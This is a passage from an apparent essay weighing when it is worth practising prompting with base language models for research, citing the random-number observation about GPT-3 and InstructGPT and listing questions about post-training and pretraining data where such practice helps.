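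A related problem is that much of what skilled users know exists only in chat logs and conversations, where outsiders can't check it, and it may be out of date by the next model. Some of it has turned out to be right. According to Astral Codex Ten, janus observed that an older GPT-3 gave varied replies when told to pick a random number, while InstructGPT nearly always chose 63 at the same temperature. Jang and colleagues measured much the same effect years later. But nobody has counted the hunches from that period that failed, so one success is weak evidence for the rest. Written forecasts would let researchers count the failures as well as the successes.

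Base models are also hard to put to practical use. Few real documents continue with exactly the program or report that someone needs, and a chat model will usually write it on request. Even janus has since moved on to chat models. This is a strong objection to using base models as tools but a weaker one to studying them, since research subjects, such as a biologist's fruit flies, don't need to have practical uses.

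Practising with base models also takes time. A researcher who wants to know how often an assistant lies to its users should spend that time testing the assistant, because base-model practice can't measure the rate. For the best-known assistants, the base model isn't available anyway.

Practising is worth the time when the question is about the base model or what training did to it. Anyone studying which traits post-training adds needs a matched pair of base and post-trained models, and needs to prompt the base model well enough that its failures aren't just the result of bad prompts. Practice is also worthwhile for tracing a trait to the pretraining data, for simulating a varied population of human writers, and probably for predicting what a new dataset will teach a model, which even the strongest chat models do poorly when simply asked. For these questions, spending a week on exercises is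 much better than losing an experiment to a badly framed prompt. A learner who still can't beat the baseline after fifty forecasts would do better to work with someone who can, or to choose another method.
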